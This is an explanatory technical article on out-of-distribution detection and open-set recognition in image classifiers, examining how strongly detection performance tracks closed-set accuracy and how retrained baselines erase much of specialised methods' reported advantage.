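# Does out-of-distribution detection improve only because classifiers become more accurate?

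## What does it mean for a classifier to recognise an unfamiliar input, and how is it scored?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list. Developers train it on pictures that people have labelled, then test it on new pictures of the same classes. The share of test pictures it labels correctly is its closed-set accuracy, which many papers call in-distribution accuracy. This accuracy covers only pictures that belong to one of the listed classes, but a classifier in daily use will eventually receive a picture that belongs to none of them.

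*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2016) gives examples from networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs whose standard version has 1,000 classes. The output for a photograph of rocks, which had no class on the list, was "baseball", and the output for a fish of an unlisted kind was "hammerhead shark". The networks were working normally. The last step of such a network picks the class with the highest output, and the list has no entry for "none of these", so the network assigns every input to a listed class.

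A classifier can recognise an input as unfamiliar without naming it. Along with a label, it only has to produce a score that tends to be high for inputs from its own classes and low for everything else. A threshold on that score can then separate the two groups.

### Two tasks and their protocols

Open-set recognition, one of two research fields that work on this problem, aims to classify known classes while flagging inputs from classes never seen in training. *A Survey on Open-Set Image Recognition* (Sun and Dong, 2023) illustrates this with handwritten digits. A model trained only on 0s and 1s should still tell them apart, but should flag a 2 or a 3 as unfamiliar. To build a benchmark, researchers train a model on some classes of a dataset and hold out the rest as unknowns. *Open-Set Recognition* (Vaze, Han and colleagues, 2021) uses the standard tests. In one, a model trains on six of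 the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and the other four appear only at test time. On the harder TinyImageNet, 20 classes are known and 180 are unknown. Researchers train on five different splits of each dataset and average the results.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs that come from a different source or different classes than the training data, which is called in-distribution (ID) data. Researchers train a model on a whole dataset and use other datasets as the unknowns. For example, they might test a model trained on all ten CIFAR-10 classes on photographs of house numbers or close-ups of textures. An OOD benchmark therefore needs only one trained model for many test datasets, while open-set recognition needs a new model for every split (Wang, Vaze and Han, 2024, *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set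 Recognition*). However, some of the supposed unknowns may show known classes. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) had to remove 1,207 TinyImageNet images that belonged to CIFAR-10 classes from *OpenOOD*, a suite that runs 35 methods on common tests.

The protocols also differ on the use of extra training data. In OOD detection, developers can collect outlier images and train on them as examples of what to reject, a technique called outlier exposure. Open-set recognition discourages this. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace the restriction to open-set recognition theory, which requires a guaranteed bound on the risk from unknown inputs.

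Researchers disagree about how much open-set recognition differs from OOD detection. Yang and colleagues argue in *OpenOOD* that the two tasks differ only in their evaluation protocol. Vaze and colleagues limit open-set recognition to semantic shift, a change in what a picture depicts, and say OOD detection covers every kind of shift, including covariate shift, a change only in how the picture looks (its style, noise or lighting). The distinction matters in practice. A held-out CIFAR-10 class comes from the same collection as the training classes and looks much like them, but a photograph of a house number differs in both subject and general appearance, so a detector might catch it by responding to appearance alone. Researchers therefore call inputs that closely resemble the training classes near-OOD and those that plainly do not far-OOD.

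### From the network's outputs to a score

The simplest detectors reuse numbers that the classifier computes anyway. A deep network first turns an image x into a list of numbers, its feature vector. For each class k the final layer then computes one raw output, the logit zₖ, as a weighted sum of the features. Logits can take any value, so networks usually pass them through the softmax function, which converts them into positive numbers that add up to 1:

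pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the largest of these, and the maximum logit score (MLS, or MaxLogit) is the largest logit before the conversion:

MSP(x) = maxₖ pₖ

MLS(x) = maxₖ zₖ

A low value of either score means "unknown". The choice of score doesn't change the predicted label, because the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability. But the two scores can rank inputs in opposite order, as two inputs to a three-class network show.

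| Input | Logits | Softmax probabilities | MSP | MLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (10, 9, 0) | (0.73, 0.27, 0.00) | 0.73 | 10 |
| B | (3, 0, 0) | (0.91, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.91 | 3 |

Input B scores as more familiar under MSP, but input A scores as far more familiar under MLS. Input A might be a clear photograph of a shark, given to a network with two similar shark classes. The evidence for "shark" is strong, but the two classes split the probability. Input B produces little evidence for any class, but slightly more for one than for the others.

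The conflict arises because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so (10, 9, 0) and (0, −1, −10) give identical results. Softmax also divides all the probability among the known classes, leaving none for an unknown class, as Sun and Dong note. Vaze and colleagues prefer the logit because unfamiliar images tend to produce shorter feature vectors, and hence smaller logits, and softmax normalisation discards much of that information.

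### Scoring the detector

A detector in use needs a threshold t. It accepts an input as known when the score is at least t and flags it otherwise. Lowering t lets more unknown inputs through, while raising it flags more inputs that the classifier could have handled. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers mostly report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of known inputs accepted against the share of unknown inputs accepted as t varies. The AUROC is also the probability that a random known input gets a higher score than a random unknown one (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016, *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*).

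For a small sample, one can calculate AUROC by hand. Suppose three known inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two unknown inputs score 0.6 and 0.3, which makes six pairs of one known and one unknown input. The known inputs at 0.9 and 0.8 score higher than both unknowns, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than only the unknown at 0.3. The known input scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. Chance gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

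AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a network's top probability can be fairly good for ranking inputs even when it is useless as a measure of confidence. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, and the average top probability was 91%. Yet the AUROC of MSP for telling the noise from real digits was 90%, because real digits usually scored even higher.

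A second common measure, the false positive rate at 95% recall (FPR95), is the share of unknown inputs the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the known ones. Lower is better. In the small example, accepting at least 95% of three known inputs means accepting all three, so the threshold is 0.4. The detector then also accepts the unknown input that scored 0.6, which makes the FPR95 50%. A detector with a fairly good AUROC can therefore miss half of the unknown inputs at a threshold a cautious developer might choose.

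Neither measure takes into account whether the classifier's label is right, so any link between detection and closed-set accuracy has to be established by experiment. In principle, a network could label every known image correctly and still have an AUROC of 50%, or mislabel many known images and still separate known from unknown without error.

Failure detection, a related task, involves accuracy directly because the aim is to flag the inputs that the classifier will label wrongly, whether or not their class is known. Hendrycks and Gimpel also used MSP for this. Its AUROC for separating right from wrong answers was 97% on handwritten digits (1.7% test error), 93% on CIFAR-10 (5% error) and 87% on the hundred-class CIFAR-100 (21% error). They noted that the scores fell as test error rose, though three datasets that differ so much in difficulty are weak evidence for a general rule.

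The choice between MSP and MLS also affects AUROC, mainly when there are many classes. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) introduced MLS, under the name MaxLogit, on the grounds that large datasets contain many look-alike classes, so ordinary images end up like input A in the table. For a network trained on Places365, which has 365 kinds of scene, MLS raised the average AUROC from 76.0% to 85.8%. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes overlap little, the gain was 0.14 points. MSP did better when an ImageNet classifier was tested on images in which every pixel was randomly set to one of two extremes, reaching 89% compared with 79% for MLS.

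### Families of detectors

Both scores are used by post-hoc detectors, which score inputs using an already trained classifier without retraining it. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) separates these detectors from training-based methods and groups them by the information they use. In simplified form, there are three families.

- Output-based detectors read the score off the logits or the softmax probabilities. MSP and MLS are the plainest cases.
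- Feature-based detectors are post-hoc too, but compare the network's internal representation of an input with those of the training data, for instance by its distance to the nearest training images or to the average of each class.
- Training-based methods change how the network learns, through a different loss function, artificial "unknown" examples or, where the protocol allows it, real outliers.

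Some detectors fit more than one of these categories. ReAct, for example, caps unusually large activations inside the network and then computes an output-based score from the result. For comparisons with accuracy, the most important distinction is between post-hoc and training-based methods. A purely post-hoc score leaves the classifier and its accuracy unchanged, so any improvement in detection is a fixed-model gain, whereas a training-based method produces a different classifier whose accuracy may also have changed.

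### The field up to 2021

The idea that a classifier should sometimes decline to answer is much older than deep learning. In *Toward Open Set Recognition*, Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) gave the first formal definition of the problem in which inputs may belong to unknown classes. In their example, a classifier separates dogs from birds and frogs with a single flat boundary. It labels everything on the dog side a dog, including a raccoon, however far the input lies from any dog in the training data. They called the region far from all known data open space, and defined open space risk as the fraction of the region labelled "dog" that lies in it. They proposed that a good recogniser minimises a weighted sum of this risk and the ordinary error on the training data. Their method added a second, parallel boundary on the far side of the dogs, so that only inputs between the two boundaries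 are labelled "dog".

They also proposed a measure of how open a problem is:

openness = 1 − √(2 × training classes / (testing classes + target classes))

The target classes are the classes the system has to identify. Openness is 0% for an ordinary closed-set test, 13% for the CIFAR-10 split with six known classes out of ten, and 57% for the TinyImageNet split.

Bendale and Boult extended this research to deep networks with OpenMax, a replacement for the softmax layer. OpenMax stores the average final-layer output for each class, uses an input's distance from these averages to estimate how likely the input is to be an outlier, and moves probability to an extra "unknown" class accordingly. They objected in principle to thresholding the softmax output, because this rejects uncertain predictions, and an unknown input can still produce a confident prediction. Boult, Cruz and colleagues later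 summarised this objection as "uncertain is not unknown" in *Learning and the Unknown* (2019).

Hendrycks and Gimpel showed that the threshold the objection was aimed at worked rather well. MSP separated test images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 95% for a network trained on CIFAR-10 and 91% for one trained on CIFAR-100. They offered it as a starting point and hoped that others would surpass it. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and describes MSP as a baseline that was still not trivial to beat.

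Researchers soon reported improvements on MSP. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, built on it with a method called ODIN. ODIN divides the logits by a large constant before the softmax step and slightly alters the input image to widen the gap between the scores of known and unknown inputs. The reported advances were larger in open-set recognition. Vaze and colleagues collected the published scores, which put the MSP baseline at 67.7% on the CIFAR-10 split and 57.7% on TinyImageNet. OpenMax scored about the same, with 69.5% and 57.6%. By 2020 OpenHybrid, which trains a classifier together with a model of the data's probability density, had reached 95.0% and 79.3%. Gaps of more than 20 points made detecting unknowns look like a separate skill that needed its own methods.

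Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detection as an AI safety problem from the start, because classifiers often fail silently, returning a wrong answer with high confidence. Their example was a medical diagnosis model that keeps classifying difficult cases when it should flag them for a doctor. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that a system given a warning can switch to a conservative fallback or defer to human judgement. In the survey by Yang and colleagues, the example is a self-driving car that alerts the driver and hands over control when the scene resembles nothing in its training data. These uses require a signal that the classifier's answer may be worthless, but they don't require a better answer. It was therefore natural to count detection as a safety property, distinct from the accuracy that developers were pursuing anyway.

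Researchers in this field mostly treated accuracy as something to protect. The survey by Yang and colleagues includes in its definition of OOD detection the requirement that it not harm classification of the known classes. Vaze and colleagues observed that work on open-set recognition largely treated classification and detection separately. When they tested the two together, accuracy and detection rose together, although they had also described a reason to expect a conflict. A stronger classifier might have overfitted its internal representation to the training classes, keeping the features that distinguish those classes from one another and losing others that could mark an object as new. A new object would then land close to some known class and receive a high score. By this reasoning, the most accurate classifiers would have been the worst at detecting unfamiliar inputs.

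## How strong was the link between accuracy and detection reported in 2022?

Vaze and colleagues put this expectation to the test, and the result went the other way. Their paper appeared online in autumn 2021 and was an oral presentation in April 2022 at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. For each classifier they measured closed-set accuracy and AUROC. They summarised the relation between the two with Pearson's correlation coefficient:

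r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(dᵢ − d̄) / √(Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(dᵢ − d̄)²)

Here aᵢ is the accuracy of classifier i, dᵢ is its AUROC, and ā and d̄ are the averages. The coefficient is 1 when all the points lie on a rising straight line and 0 when there is no linear relation. Its square is the share of the variation in one measure that a straight line accounts for. The coefficient describes how tightly the points follow the line but not how steep the line is, so it can be close to 1 whether detection improves a lot or only slightly as accuracy rises.

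### The experiments

The first experiment used the small benchmarks of open-set recognition and one light network with nine convolutional layers. Vaze and colleagues trained the network in three ways. The first was ordinary classification training, with MSP as the detection score. The second was ARPL, from *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition* (2021). ARPL learns a "reciprocal point" for each class, a location in feature space that stands for everything outside the class. The farther an input is from that point, the more likely it is judged to belong to the class. The third, ARPL+CS, adds artificial "confusing samples", which the network learns to place at equal distances from all the reciprocal points.

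The datasets were handwritten digits (MNIST), house numbers (SVHN), CIFAR-10, TinyImageNet, and CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50, which combine four known classes from CIFAR-10 with 10 or 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100. Vaze and colleagues tested each method on five class splits of each dataset. Accuracy and AUROC correlated at 0.95, and the pattern held when they added a fourth method.

A larger test used pretrained ImageNet classifiers from several architecture families. It compared their performance on two sets of 1,000 ImageNet classes that they had not been trained to recognize, an "Easy" set far in meaning from the known classes and a "Hard" set close to them. A smaller test measured OOD detection with CIFAR-100 networks.

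| Classifiers compared | Unknown images | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| One light network, three methods, several small datasets | Held-out or CIFAR-100 classes | 0.95 |
| Several architecture families trained on ImageNet | Hard set / Easy set | 0.88 / 0.63 |
| ResNets trained on ImageNet | Hard set / Easy set | 0.99 / 1.00 |
| Four ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.97 |

The relation between accuracy and detection was almost perfectly linear among ResNets, a family of convolutional networks that come in several depths. Across families, a straight line accounted for about 77% of the variation in AUROC on the Hard set and only 40% on the Easy set. Vaze and colleagues attribute the weaker correlations to the large differences between architectures.

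Only the CIFAR-100 test in the table follows the OOD detection protocol. Findings from open-set recognition may still carry over to OOD detection, because Wang and colleagues later found that methods that do well on one task tend to do well on the other.

### Easy datasets and hard datasets

The 0.95 correlation pools points from several datasets, some of which are harder than others for both classification and detection. Handwritten digits are easy to classify, and an unfamiliar digit is fairly easy to spot. Both tasks are difficult on TinyImageNet. Combining such datasets will produce a positive correlation even if making a classifier more accurate on any one of them does nothing for detection.

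Published results for a single method suggest how large this effect could be. *Adversarial Motorial Prototype Framework for Open Set Recognition* (2021) introduced MPF, which trains a network to gather each class around a learned centre. The paper reports both accuracy and detection performance on the same benchmarks.

| Dataset | MPF closed-set accuracy (%) | MPF AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.8 | 99.6 |
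| SVHN | 96.7 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR+50 | 96.5 | 94.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5 | 89.9 |
| TinyImageNet | 75.4 | 76.0 |

All five rows use the same method and architecture, yet the correlation between accuracy and detection across them is 0.98, or 0.96 without TinyImageNet. Differences between datasets could therefore produce a correlation like 0.95 on their own, so the link has to be tested with comparisons within one dataset.

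Across the five class splits of TinyImageNet, the standard deviation of the plain classifier's accuracy was 4.8 points, but that of its AUROC was only 1.4 points. The slope of a line fitted to AUROC against accuracy cannot exceed the ratio of the second number to the first, so an extra point of accuracy went with at most 0.28 points of AUROC. For ARPL and ARPL+CS, the limits are 0.30 and 0.35. This weak relation is perhaps not surprising, because a split raises accuracy if its known classes happen to be easy to tell apart, which need not make the unknown classes easier to detect.

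Changing how the network is trained gives a result much more favourable to the link. Vaze and colleagues compared nine set-ups of the plain classifier on TinyImageNet, using the same architecture and splits. Accuracy ranged from 64.3% to 85.3% and AUROC from 68.9% to 84.0%, with a correlation of 0.93. On a fitted line, AUROC rises by about 0.6 points for each point of accuracy, and leaving out the two weakest set-ups hardly changes the correlation. The nine set-ups are not independent, since most add an improvement to the one before. A few of the changes also affected only the scoring or combined several networks. Even so, these results are better evidence for the link than the 0.95 correlation, because differences in dataset difficulty cannot explain them.

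Accuracy and detection are less closely related when comparing training methods. The MPF paper also compares methods on a ResNet-50 trained on 100 ImageNet classes, with the other 900 as unknowns. An ordinary softmax classifier reached 80.0% accuracy and an AUROC of 89.1%. ARPL had almost the same accuracy, 80.5%, but an AUROC of 94.4%. RPL, an earlier version of ARPL, was five points less accurate than the ordinary classifier but still detected unknowns better, with an AUROC of 93.9%. The ordinary classifier may have been undertrained, as Vaze and colleagues found for the published baselines on smaller datasets. But taken at face value, these results suggest that detection can improve by several points with no gain in accuracy.

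### Few models behind the highest values

The correlations nearest to 1 come from narrow comparisons. The four CIFAR-100 networks have a correlation of 0.97, but with only four networks, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from 0.13 to above 0.99, so the link could be weak or very strong.

The ResNet results on ImageNet are also limited because the models differ mainly in depth, and the deeper ones are usually more accurate. Any property that improves steadily with depth will therefore correlate almost perfectly with accuracy, even if accuracy has no effect on it. A correlation of 1.00 within one family is equally consistent with accuracy driving detection and with larger networks being better at both.

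Vaze and colleagues reported two exceptions to the trend. On the small benchmarks, the relation looked less clear at very high accuracy. They suggested that AUROC is also near its maximum there, which would hide any pattern, but they allowed that the relation itself may weaken as accuracy nears its limit. The other exception was a vision transformer (ViT), a network that divides an image into patches and relates every patch to every other. It did not fit the trend on either the Easy or the Hard set.

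### Pretraining and the vision transformer

Unlike most of the other networks, the ViT was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the full ImageNet collection of about 21,000 classes, before being fine-tuned on the usual 1,000. This gave it an advantage, because the "unknown" classes in the experiment came from the same collection and it had already seen labelled examples of some of them. This may not be the whole explanation, since an MLP-Mixer, an architecture without convolutions or attention, had the same pretraining and Vaze and colleagues did not single it out as an exception.

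*Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?* (2023) uses the term "PT-OOD" for inputs that fall outside the classifier's own classes but resemble its pretraining data. They are a growing problem because developers now commonly start from a large pretrained network and adapt it lightly.

The benefit of pretraining was visible before the 2022 paper. In June 2021, Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, fine-tuned pretrained networks on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the unknown data. This is a near-OOD test because the datasets have some nearly identical classes, such as "truck" and "pickup truck". The best previous AUROC was about 85%. A pretrained ViT reached 96% with a feature-based score and 92% with plain MSP.

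Their results also make it possible to compare networks of similar accuracy. The table is in order of accuracy, and every AUROC uses MSP.

| Network fine-tuned on CIFAR-100 | Accuracy (%) | AUROC, CIFAR-10 as unknown (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BiT, smaller ResNet | 87.0 | 81.2 |
| ViT, fine-tuning stopped early | 88.7 | 88.8 |
| ViT, pretrained without labels | 89.0 | 81.3 |
| MLP-Mixer | 90.4 | 90.2 |
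| ViT | 91.0 | 91.9 |
| BiT, larger ResNet | 91.6 | 83.7 |
| ViT combined with a ResNet | 91.7 | 92.1 |

The larger BiT network was slightly more accurate than the plain ViT, but its AUROC was eight points lower. With the datasets swapped, so that CIFAR-10 was known and CIFAR-100 unknown, the same BiT network and the MLP-Mixer were both about 97.5% accurate, but BiT's AUROC was 85.3% and the MLP-Mixer's was 96.3%.

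The second and third rows are the most informative comparison because both networks are ViTs with almost the same accuracy. The one pretrained with labels scored more than seven points higher at detecting unknown images. That is what one would expect if learning the names of many other classes beforehand helps, although the two pretraining procedures differed in more than the labels.

Results from *Open Set Recognition using Vision Transformer with an Additional Detection Head* (2022) also suggest a weak link. The method fine-tunes a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K, then adds a separate detection layer, leaving the classifier unchanged. On TinyImageNet, whose classes come from ImageNet, it reached 95.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 97.7%. On MNIST, its accuracy was higher, at 99.7%, but its AUROC was only 95.8%, below even the published MSP baseline of 97.8%. Across the same five datasets as the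 MPF table, the correlation between the method's accuracy and AUROC is only about 0.3. The paper suggests that the ViT does poorly on digits because the digit datasets are small. Another possibility is that pretraining on photographs of objects taught the network little about unfamiliar digits.

Pretraining often improves accuracy as well as detection. In a test on bacterial DNA, Fort and colleagues replaced a convolutional network with a pretrained transformer, and accuracy on the ten known classes of bacteria rose from 85.9% to 89.8%. The AUROC of MSP for detecting classes discovered later rose from 65.8% to 73.5%. But the image results show that equally accurate classifiers can differ by ten points in AUROC, even with the same simple score.

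### A replication with 525 classifiers

*A framework for benchmarking class-out-of-distribution detection and its application to ImageNet* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) tested the link on a far larger sample of 525 publicly available ImageNet classifiers, all scored with MSP.

They drew the unknown classes from ImageNet-21K, after removing any that would make the test unfair. For example, they removed "bear" because "brown bear" is a known class, and "pool table" because pictures of one usually contain a "pool ball", which is also a known class. They kept look-alikes that an expert could distinguish, such as the viceroy butterfly, which closely resembles the monarch, a known class. All 525 models labelled more than half of the viceroy pictures as monarchs.

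The unusual feature of the study is that each model got its own set of tests:

1. The model scored 150 images from every unknown class, and the average confidence became that class's difficulty for that model.
2. Galil and colleagues sorted the unknown classes by difficulty and formed overlapping groups of 1,000 neighbouring classes.
3. They picked 11 groups at equal steps, from the easiest (level 0) to the hardest (level 10).
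4. They computed the AUROC for each level from 50 fresh images per class, with the ordinary ImageNet validation images as the known inputs.

This design was meant to avoid a bias in an earlier benchmark, ImageNet-O. Its creators had selected images that fooled one network, a ResNet-50, which then came last of the 525 models on that benchmark. Under the new design, two models at the same level are usually tested on different classes, but comparisons are still sound at the hardest level. If model A does better on its own worst classes than model B does on B's worst classes, then A must also beat B on B's worst classes, because no other group is harder for A than its own worst. The same argument works in reverse at the easiest level, but it doesn't hold for the levels in between.

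Galil and colleagues found a correlation of 0.65 between accuracy and average AUROC, using Spearman's correlation, which is calculated from the models' ranks instead of their raw scores. Accuracy was the best predictor of detection among the factors they examined, ahead of model size, which had a correlation of 0.45. If accuracy and AUROC are both roughly bell-shaped, a rank correlation of 0.65 means that the more accurate of two randomly chosen models is also the better detector about 73% of the time. With a correlation of 0.95, that would rise to about 90%.

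The correlation stayed between 0.60 and 0.73 at difficulty levels 0 to 8 but weakened at the two hardest levels. Accuracy therefore predicted detection less well for the unknown classes that each model was most likely to mistake for known ones.

Correlations within architecture families varied widely, which is a reason for caution about the near-perfect ResNet figures. Most families followed the general trend for accuracy, but many had too few models to support a conclusion. The correlation between model size and AUROC was 0.91 among ViTs and 0.79 among ResNets, but −0.94 in one small family of transformers and −1.0 in another.

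There were also whole groups of exceptions:

- Some ViTs detected unknown classes better than every other kind of model, and one large ViT came first at all 11 levels. Other ViTs did not stand out, even when their training had used a similar amount of data. Overlap with pretraining classes could have helped some of the successful ones, but Galil and colleagues also list among them a recipe from work on ViTs trained without pretraining.
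- CLIP, which learns to match pictures with captions, needed no training on the known ImageNet classes. Its best version had a higher average AUROC than 96% of the other models, though it fell below the median at the hardest level. It used a different score, the similarity between the picture and the class name, and its detection was mediocre with softmax.
- Distillation, in which a network learns to imitate the outputs of another, improved detection in comparisons between otherwise identical models. Galil and colleagues did not hold accuracy fixed in these pairs, so part of the gain may simply follow the trend.

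Among the most accurate 20% of models, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC dropped to between 0.34 and 0.43. The underlying relation may be no weaker for these models, because a correlation normally shrinks when the data cover a narrower range. If two normally distributed measures have a correlation between 0.60 and 0.73, keeping only the top 20% on one of them lowers it to between 0.33 and 0.45, almost exactly the range that Galil and colleagues observed. The drop therefore does not confirm what Vaze and colleagues had suspected from their own plot, that the link fades once classifiers become good. By contrast, pooling easy and hard datasets raises the correlation because it widens the range of accuracies.

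Whatever the cause, a developer choosing between two models in that top 20% would find that the more accurate one was the better detector only about 63% of the time. Failure detection was a better guide in this group. A model's AUROC on that task had a correlation of 0.54 to 0.77 with its ability to detect unknown classes, compared with 0.4 to 0.5 across all 525 models.

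## How much of the specialised methods' advantage disappeared against a better-trained baseline?

If detection rises with accuracy, ordinary improvements in training should make a plain classifier a better detector. Vaze and colleagues tested this on the MSP baseline. Its published AUROC on TinyImageNet was 57.7%, more than 20 points behind the best specialised methods. With longer training, stronger augmentation, label smoothing and MLS as the score, a plain classifier reached 83.0%, ahead of ARPL+CS (78.2%) and OpenHybrid (79.3%).

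### Where the weak baseline came from

The 57.7% figure originally comes from *Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* (Neal, Olson and colleagues, 2018), which established the standard open-set tests. Its method, OSRCI, generates artificial images just outside the known classes and trains the classifier to assign them to an extra "unknown" class. OSRCI scored 58.6%. Vaze and colleagues checked the public code and found that every model had trained for only 30 epochs, or passes through the training images, which treated the methods equally but left all the networks undertrained. On CIFAR-10, with only six known classes to tell apart, the baseline mislabelled about one test image in five.

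Later papers copied the baseline's AUROC from 2018 and compared it with new methods that were trained for longer. *Adversarial Reciprocal Points Learning for Open Set Recognition* lists 57.7% for the baseline and 78.2% for ARPL+CS. A second comparison in the same paper, for which the researchers trained the baseline themselves, suggests that the first was misleading. It reports the open-set classification rate (OSCR), which is calculated like AUROC except that a known input counts only if the classifier both accepts it and labels it correctly. OSCR therefore can't exceed AUROC when both use the same score. Yet the new baseline's OSCR was higher than the copied AUROC on all six datasets. On CIFAR-10 its OSCR was 83.8%, so its AUROC must have been at least that high, compared with the copied figure of 67.7%.

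Short training may not be the only reason the old figure was so low. The ARPL paper attributes the low figure to a hinge loss that made optimisation difficult, although Neal and colleagues describe training the classifier with the usual cross-entropy loss. Neal and colleagues also shrank the TinyImageNet images to 32 × 32 pixels, whereas the ARPL experiments used 64 × 64.

Copying a baseline in this way is a benchmarking fault because a new method's apparent advantage then includes the effect of everything else that changed in the meantime. Vaze and colleagues note that new methods typically came with their own learning-rate schedules, networks or augmentations, and that many papers left out closed-set accuracy. In the scores they collected, for example, RPL rose from 70.2% to 80.9% on TinyImageNet when a 40-layer network replaced the usual small one.

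### Retraining the baseline step by step

Vaze and colleagues started from the ARPL paper's settings and improved them in stages. Each row below shows what changed from the previous one.

| Change | Accuracy (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Start: 100 epochs, random crops, MSP | 64.3 | 68.9 |
| MLS replaces MSP | 64.3 | 69.6 |
| 200 epochs, cosine learning-rate schedule | 77.7 | 74.8 |
| CutOut replaces random crops | 77.6 | 75.4 |
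| RandAugment replaces CutOut | 79.8 | 76.6 |
| 600 epochs, schedule restarts twice | 82.5 | 78.2 |
| Learning-rate warm-up | 82.5 | 78.4 |
| Label smoothing | 84.2 | 83.0 |
| Five networks combined | 85.3 | 84.0 |

CutOut and RandAugment are forms of augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. CutOut blanks out a patch, and RandAugment applies randomly chosen transformations. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the network's weights. Warm-up raises it gradually from zero at the start of training, and a cosine schedule then lowers it smoothly.

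In the first row, the baseline uses the ARPL paper's own settings and reaches 68.9%, which cuts the lead of ARPL+CS from 20.5 points to 9.3. This correction accounts for 11.2 of the 25.3 points between the published baseline and the final 83.0%. Switching to MLS adds 0.7, longer training and better augmentation add 8.8, and label smoothing adds 4.6. Vaze and colleagues excluded the combined networks in the last row from their comparison with other methods.

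The strengths of RandAugment and label smoothing were chosen by accuracy on held-out images of known classes, without using any images of unknown classes. Better detection was therefore a by-product of tuning for accuracy, as expected if the two are linked.

But the same table gives reason to doubt that accuracy itself was the cause. From the second row to the warm-up row, all scored with MLS, accuracy rises by 18.2 points and AUROC by 8.8, or about half a point per point of accuracy. At that rate, the 1.7 points of accuracy from label smoothing should have come with about 0.8 points of AUROC, but AUROC rose by 4.6. The move to 600 epochs raised accuracy more, by 2.7 points, but raised AUROC by only 1.6. Vaze and colleagues' main text gives the largest jump as an example of longer training, but in their detailed breakdown the rows before and after it both use 600 epochs and differ only in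 label smoothing.

Label smoothing changes the target that the network learns. Ordinary training aims for a probability of 1 on the correct class and 0 on the rest. With K classes and smoothing strength β, the targets become:

correct class: 1 − β + β/K

every other class: β/K

At the typical smoothing strength of 0.1, with 20 classes, the target is 0.905 for the correct class and 0.005 for each of the others. Pushing the correct logit ever further above the others no longer reduces the training loss. Smoothing therefore directly affects the numbers that MSP and MLS use, and can change detection even if accuracy stays the same. Vaze and colleagues report a best strength of 0.9 for TinyImageNet. If they mean β as defined here, the targets were only 0.145 and 0.045, which is very strong smoothing.

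Label smoothing does not always improve detection. Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, added training techniques one at a time on 200 ImageNet classes. Label smoothing raised accuracy but clearly lowered the AUROC of MLS, the opposite of the TinyImageNet result. *SmoothOperator* (2026) proposes a modified form of label smoothing as an open-set method. This form changed AUROC by between −0.2 and +0.7 points with two detectors, NNGuide and PostMax, on datasets of birds, aircraft and cars.

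Vaze and colleagues found that the best label smoothing strength was zero on every dataset except TinyImageNet, so smoothing cannot explain the baseline's large gains on the other five. On CIFAR-10, for example, the AUROC of MSP rose by 22.4 points over the published figure. *Adaptive Label Smoothing for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) counts their work among studies in which label smoothing showed no advantage, though that doesn't fit the TinyImageNet result.

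Most of the improvement accompanied higher accuracy. However, Vaze and colleagues changed the training recipe, which affects the features and logits as well as the accuracy. Their results are equally consistent with accuracy driving detection and with better training improving both.

### The same training for the specialised methods

Comparing a retrained baseline with other methods' published scores is also unfair, because now the plain classifier has the better training recipe. Vaze and colleagues therefore retrained OSRCI and ARPL+CS too, with longer schedules, stronger augmentation and, where it helped, label smoothing. All figures below are AUROC in per cent.

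| Method | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | TinyImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, published | 97.8 | 88.6 | 67.7 | 81.6 | 80.5 | 57.7 | 79.0 |
| OSRCI, published | 98.8 | 91.0 | 69.9 | 83.8 | 82.7 | 58.6 | 80.8 |
| ARPL+CS, published | 99.7 | 96.7 | 91.0 | 97.1 | 95.1 | 78.2 | 93.0 |
| OpenHybrid, published | 99.5 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 96.2 | 95.5 | 79.3 | 93.4 |
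| OSRCI, retrained | 98.5 | 89.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 62.6 | 86.6 |
| ARPL+CS, retrained | 99.2 | 96.8 | 93.9 | 98.1 | 96.7 | 82.5 | 94.5 |
| MSP, retrained | 98.6 | 96.0 | 90.1 | 95.6 | 94.0 | 82.7 | 92.8 |
| MLS, retrained | 99.3 | 97.1 | 93.6 | 97.9 | 96.5 | 83.0 | 94.6 |

In the published scores, ARPL+CS leads MSP by an average of 14 points. After retraining, it trails the MLS baseline by an average of 0.03 points, and the two differ by at most half a point on any dataset. ARPL+CS also took three times as long to train on TinyImageNet, at 7.5 hours per class split. OSRCI went from slightly ahead of MSP to about six points behind, although only its final classifier was trained the new way.

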